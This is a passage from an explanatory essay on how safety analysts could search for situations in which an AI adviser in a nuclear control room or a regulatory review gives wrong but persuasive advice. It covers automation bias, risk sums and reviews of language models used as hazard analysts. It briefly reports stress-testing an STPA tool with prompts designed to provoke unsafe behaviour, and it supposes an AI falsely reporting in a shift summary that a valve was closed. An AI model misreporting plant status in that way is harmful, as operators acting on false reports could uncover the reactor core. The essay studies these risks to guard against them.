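Interviews cannot replace the last step. Stein notes that pilots in the simulator shut down an engine because of a false alert after saying they would not.

### Advice to stop the emergency cooling

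An AI adviser that reads a reactor's instruments and recommends the next action could cause harm by telling the crew to stop the emergency water pumps while the reactor is still losing water. Designers cannot forbid it to ever recommend stopping the pumps, because doing so is sometimes necessary. In *From Checklists to Chatbots*, Hildebrandt and Arigi (2025) had a language model list what a crew must do after a tube bursts in a steam generator. The list included stopping the pumps when the right conditions hold, between 30 and 60 minutes after the break.

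The analysts would therefore look for accidents in which those conditions only appear to hold. A leak at the top of the pressurizer makes the water level rise, as it did at Three Mile Island. If a temperature sensor also reads too low, the water seems further below boiling than it is, and a procedure's checks may all seem to pass. The analysts could vary the leak's size and position and the sensor error, and record how often the adviser recommends stopping the pumps. They should also vary what the crew has told the adviser, because it may answer a neutral question correctly but give the wrong answer after the crew has mentioned a burst tube.

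Several things would make this advice easy to believe. Crews learn to fear an overfull pressurizer, and they stop the pumps successfully in many training exercises. The adviser might quote the correct procedure step and the true water level. Evidence against the advice, such as water collecting on the reactor building floor, might be on a different screen.

Recovery depends on someone looking at that evidence. A technical adviser who checks the plant's safety functions separately could catch the mistake, but the check adds little if the adviser reads a summary from the same AI or relies on the same faulty sensor. The analysts would also need to calculate how long the core would stay covered after the pumps stopped, and compare this with how long crews take to notice and restart them.

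For the final test, some crews would face the accident with the wrong recommendation and its explanation, others would see the recommendation alone, and a control group would have no adviser. A test with few crews gives only a rough estimate. If 11 of 14 crews followed the advice, the true rate could be from 49% to 95%. That estimate would be precise enough to justify changing the system, but not to calculate its risk accurately.

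The test should also include right advice, to separate crews that judge advice well from crews that reject most of it. *Application of Signal Detection Theory in Evaluating Trust of Information*, from Idaho National Laboratory, applies a standard tool for this to language models. The measure of discrimination is

*d*′ = *z*(share of right advice followed) − *z*(share of wrong advice followed)

where *z* converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. A crew that follows 95% of right advice and 80% of wrong advice scores 1.64 − 0.84 = 0.80. One that follows 80% and 50% scores 0.84 − 0 = 0.84. The second crew makes far fewer errors of commission but is hardly any better at telling right advice from wrong. Training that only made crews more suspicious would produce the same change.

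### What the averages hide

The probability of harm from wrong advice is a sum over the conditions, as in ATHEANA's formula, with separate terms for the adviser and for recovery:

P(harm) = Σ P(*C*) × P(*W* | *C*) × P(*F* | *W*, *C*) × P(*N* | *F*, *W*, *C*)

Here *C* is a condition, *W* is wrong advice, *F* is the crew following it, and *N* is the crew failing to recover in time. The numbers below are invented, but in experiments people have followed wrong advice at rates from 0.2 to 0.8.

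| Condition | Share of accidents | Advice is wrong | Crew follows it | No recovery | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.000198 |
| Rare (leak at the top, faulty sensor) | 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.00336 |
| Total | 1.00 | | | | 0.00356 |

The rare condition accounts for one accident in 100 but about 94% of the harm. Across all accidents, the advice is wrong 1.59% of the time, the average rate of following wrong advice is 20.6%, and the average chance of no recovery is 10.6%. An analyst who multiplied these averages would get 0.00035, a tenth of the true figure.

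The shortcut fails because the adviser is most often wrong in the same condition where the crew is most likely to believe it and least likely to recover. Averages would work if the analyst took the follow rate over all wrong recommendations and the non-recovery rate over those the crews followed. In this example, those rates are 43% and 52%, and multiplying 0.0159 by both gives the correct total. But an experiment that planted errors only in ordinary cases would measure a follow rate of 20%, not 43%.

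This also affects which improvement is worth making. Eliminating every error in ordinary conditions would raise the adviser's accuracy from 98.4% to 99.4% but reduce the harm by less than 6%. Halving the chance of no recovery in the rare condition, for example by placing the contrary evidence next to the recommendation, would reduce the harm by 47% without changing accuracy.

The conclusion depends on how rare the condition is, which Dougherty and ATHEANA's developers disagreed about. With these rates, the rare condition contributes as much harm as the ordinary one if it arises in about one accident in 1,700. If it arose in one in 10,000, it would account for only about 14% of the harm. Plant records may be good enough to show whether a faulty sensor occurs in more or fewer than one accident in 1,700, even if they cannot give an exact frequency.

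The table leaves out an adviser's benefits. Nuclear AI Wiki's *PSA Integration* adds branches to a plant's risk model for right and wrong advice, and for crews that follow or override it. A full comparison would include crews that ignore right advice and crews with no adviser, some of whom would wrongly stop the pumps. The adviser might prevent more of those errors than it causes.

Because data are lacking, the wiki suggests using pessimistic values for the AI's accuracy and for automation bias, then checking whether the adviser still reduces risk. This is sensible, but the values have to be pessimistic for the rare condition itself, because pessimistic averages can still be too low. If an analyst assumed that the advice is wrong 3% of the time, that crews follow it 40% of the time and that 15% fail to recover, every value would be well above its average in the example, but their product,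 0.0018, would be about half the true figure.

### Diagnostic displays

*Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants* (Cho and Lee, 2026) describes an AI adviser whose screen helps operators diagnose abnormal conditions and choose a procedure. Its design draws on ATHEANA's division of an operator's work into four stages: detecting a problem, understanding it, planning a response and carrying it out. For each stage, Cho and Lee listed likely errors and the information that might prevent them. For example, an operator who might misread a faulty sensor needs to know which signals the system has checked, and one who might misjudge the time available needs to see how long remains before the reactor shuts down automatically.

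The screen shows the most likely diagnosis in a yellow panel and whether the plant meets the conditions for starting the matching procedure. If operators select the diagnosis, they also see other possible diagnoses, each with a confidence level. They can also request trends, the reasons for the diagnosis and detailed sensor checks. Cho and Lee wanted operators to compare several explanations instead of receiving a single answer.

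The layout may work against that aim, because a busy operator can see the leading diagnosis at a glance but has to request the alternatives. Nurses in the Ohio State study gave a prominent prediction more weight than contrary evidence that was already on the same screen. Cho and Lee describe the design without testing it on operators, and they use ATHEANA's account of how operators think but not its search for misleading situations. That search could supply cases for a test in which experimenters feed the module a faulty signal that makes the yellow panel wrong, then record how many operators open the sensor checks before choosing a procedure.

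### Slow decisions and regulatory review

Control-room crews may have minutes to judge a recommendation, while a regulator's staff may spend months on a plant's safety documents. Stein, of the Breakthrough Institute, examines the use of AI to summarise those documents, check them against the rules or flag problems for the reviewer. More time, several layers of review and the duty to justify decisions in writing should all help, but Stein argues that slow work has its own dangers. Reviewers may get used to an AI that is nearly always right, stop reading long submissions closely and lose the skill to do so. Each may also assume that a colleague has checked the AI's work.

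Stein wants regulators to ask whether anyone will catch the AI's errors when they occur. The supporting evidence comes mostly from other fields. In an experiment with clinicians from 13 US states, an accurate AI raised diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, and a systematically biased one lowered it by 11.3 points. Adding explanations to the biased AI did not significantly improve accuracy, which remained 9.1 points below the starting level. If these gains and losses simply averaged across cases, the AI would have to be misleading in more than a fifth of them before it lowered accuracy overall. A regulator could therefore see better results on average and still miss a serious group of errors.

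Stein acknowledges that there is little direct evidence from nuclear review, where such tools are still new. The paper is a plausible forecast of how things could go wrong. Stein would keep the tools and control how people use them, whereas AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* opposes generative AI in licensing altogether, on the grounds that even small errors can compromise safety limits.

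For findings that matter most to safety, Stein recommends that a qualified reviewer form a judgement before seeing the AI's. Each AI finding should link to its source, and a named person should answer for accepting it. Staff should also do some reviews without AI to keep in practice. Regulators would secretly insert errors from time to time, as in a reliance drill, and track how often reviewers change the AI's output. The inserted errors are the better measure. If reviewers used to change 10% of the AI's findings and now change 5%, only a test with known errors can show whether they have become careless or the AI is making half as many errors.

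The search procedure applies here with little change. The harmful action is approving a safety analysis that omits an important hazard, so the analysts would look for hazards that the AI tends to miss and that reviewers have stopped checking for.

### Language models as safety analysts

The search itself takes a great deal of expert time, which makes it tempting to hand part of the work to a language model. Hildebrandt and Arigi tried this in 2025 with Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model that newer ones have since overtaken. They gave it no plant documents. The model first wrote two scenarios about a burst steam generator tube, one simple and one complicated by a stuck valve, a power failure and a reduced crew. It then analysed the possible human failures with IDHEAS-ECA. Two specialists, J. Xing and J. Y. Chang, reviewed the analysis. (Both are authors of IDHEAS-ECA itself.)

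The scenarios were technically coherent. The model knew how such an accident develops and what the crew would see, although it may have mixed settings from different plants. The analysis was much weaker:

- It skipped the description of events, the timeline and the breakdown of tasks that the method requires before anyone identifies failures.
- It treated cooling the reactor and lowering its pressure as separate failures, when analysts normally combine them because each affects the other.
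- It counted warning signs from before the reactor shut down, which a risk assessment would usually leave out.
- It mixed in terms from other methods and invented codes for types of failure.
- It named the "dominant" failures without having calculated any probabilities.

A reader without Xing and Chang's knowledge could easily have missed most of these errors, because the analysis had the right headings and sensible engineering. All six failures on the model's list concerned actions the crew was supposed to take, including stopping the emergency pumps at the right time. The list did not include stopping them too early as a separate failure. The model was not using ATHEANA and nobody had asked it to search for errors of commission, but a team that started a search from such a list would be missing these errors, which are the most important ones to find.

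This was one analysis by one model, and no human analyst did the same task for comparison. People also apply these methods inconsistently, as the American simulator study found. The test shows what kinds of mistake to look for, but it gives little evidence of how often current models make them.

*Knowledge Requirements, Agentic Architectures, and Prompt Evolution for LLM-Supported Human Reliability Analysis* (Hildebrandt, 2026) proposes giving the model much less freedom. Analysts would divide the method into steps instead of asking for a whole analysis. Each step would have a "contract" specifying what information the model needs before it starts, which sources it may use, what it must produce and when it must stop. A general description of the method, for example, could define good staffing but could not serve as evidence that a particular plant has enough staff. Every claim would carry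 a label, such as "unsupported," "analyst judgement required" or "reviewed and accepted."

Analysts could test such a system by leaving out a document it needs. If the procedure for a task is missing, the system should report the gap instead of producing a plausible description of the task. Hildebrandt also suggests having other AI agents challenge the draft at fixed points, with one checking the evidence and another the calculations. But agents built on the same model may miss the same errors. Software can also check that a claim has a source, but not whether the source is good enough. The paper proposes this design but does not test it.

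*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, July 2026) describes a tool that uses a similar structure for STPA. For every control action, the software creates a blank entry for each of the four ways the action could be unsafe. The language model has to fill in each entry or explain why it does not apply. The tool listed between 45 and 183 unsafe actions per system. But the language model also writes the list of controllers and actions from which the software creates the entries, so any action it leaves out of that list gets no entries.

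Tetteh and colleagues also applied STPA to the tool itself. They identified hazards such as a report being issued with unresolved errors, or someone tampering with the description of the system being studied, and turned these into rules for the tool. On 20 test prompts designed to provoke unsafe behaviour, one set of these rules raised the average safety score from 1.03 to 1.85, while a general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest made no difference. They also reported that an earlier, more striking result disappeared when they repeated the experiment under controlled settings. Their experiments tested how the tool behaves and whether its text covers certain topics, so they do not show how many real hazards it would miss.

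Language models can also simulate the crew, as in *TEAM-SimHRA* (2026), where several AI agents act as control-room staff who may delay a diagnosis or defer to a mistaken supervisor. The pass rates for "face validity", meaning how realistic the simulation looked, were 43.5% for Three Mile Island and 52.6% for Chernobyl. These rates are modest, given that both accidents are among the best documented in history and the models were very likely trained on accounts of them. An unfamiliar accident would be a harder and more useful test.

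### When analysts rely too much on the model

An analyst who reviews an AI's list of hazards is also an operator with an AI adviser. In *The Competence Shadow*, Siddique (2026) argues that the main danger is that the list keeps analysts from thinking of other hazards. The AI's categories shape what counts as a hazard, and analysts spend their time checking its entries instead of looking for others. If they find something the AI missed, they may doubt themselves and drop it. Managers who see a draft appear in minutes may also allow less time for the whole job. Siddique estimates that reviewers would spend 60% to 70% of their effort on checking, but this figure is an assumption in a theoretical model, not a measurement.

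A useful AI tool could still make a hazard analysis worse. Suppose a system has 100 hazards, of which an analyst working alone finds 70 and the AI finds 50. If the analyst works separately and the two lists overlap only by chance, together they find 85. Of the 50 hazards the AI misses, the analyst working alone would find 35. If reading the AI's list first reduces that to 15, the total is 65, which is worse than having no AI. The analyst would have to find 20 of those 50 to match the total without AI.

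The figure of 85 is optimistic, because people and language models probably tend to miss the same obscure hazards. The example still supports Siddique's view that the order of work matters as much as the quality of the tool. Siddique describes two ways to avoid starting from the AI's draft. In one, the analysts and the AI work separately and a lead analyst combines the results. In the other, the analysts finish their own list and then ask the AI what is missing. A search team could easily adopt the second, though its members might still drop their own findings too readily when the AI does not mention them.

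Using the same language model as both adviser and analyst adds a further risk. If the model does not recognise that a leak at the top of the pressurizer is misleading, it may recommend stopping the pumps in that accident and also leave the accident off its list of dangerous situations. The search would then miss the accident because of the same error that made the adviser unsafe. Running the adviser in a simulator helps because the simulator calculates whether the core stays covered without relying on the model's judgement.

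### Whether a general-purpose model's errors can be listed

One objection to applying this search to AI advisers is that a general-purpose model can be wrong in too many ways to list. A valve light has two states, and analysts can work out what happens when each is false. A language model can misread a gauge, invent a procedure, apply a rule from another plant or agree with a confused operator. It may also respond differently the next time, and updates add new errors.

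The search does not need a list of the model's errors, because it starts from the harmful actions. Stopping the pumps has the same effect on the reactor whether the adviser recommended it because of a bad sensor or an invented rule. The number of possible actions is also limited, since an operator can stop only so many pumps and close only so many valves. In the Korean study that used CESA, the list for a leak had only 54 actions.

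This also lets a plant use some safeguards without understanding the adviser. A plant could require the crew to confirm from separate instruments that the water is well below boiling before they stop the pumps, whatever the AI recommends and however good its reasons. The safeguard would still work if the model changed, although it would delay the crew in accidents where stopping the pumps quickly is right.

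The reply is strongest where the operator's choices are limited, as in a control room or a hospital's drug-ordering system. It is weaker for an AI that helps plan a military campaign or write software, because the possible actions are almost as varied as the possible errors. Even in a control room, an action that is harmless alone may be dangerous in combination with another, and the number of combinations grows quickly.

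An adviser can also cause harm without recommending anything. If it wrongly reports in a shift-change summary that the crew has closed a leaking valve, the next crew may decide an hour later to stop the pumps. A search limited to recommendations would miss this. Analysts would have to ask what false belief would make each harmful action seem right, then look for conditions in which the AI might create that belief. STPA's questions about where an operator's beliefs come from are useful here.

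Testers who know which action is harmful must still find the conditions that lead to it. If an adviser never wrongly recommended stopping the pumps in 3,000 varied simulations, the true rate of that error could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000, at the 95% confidence level. That limit applies only to accidents like the ones simulated, so it would not cover an earthquake that damaged sensors in a way nobody had modelled.
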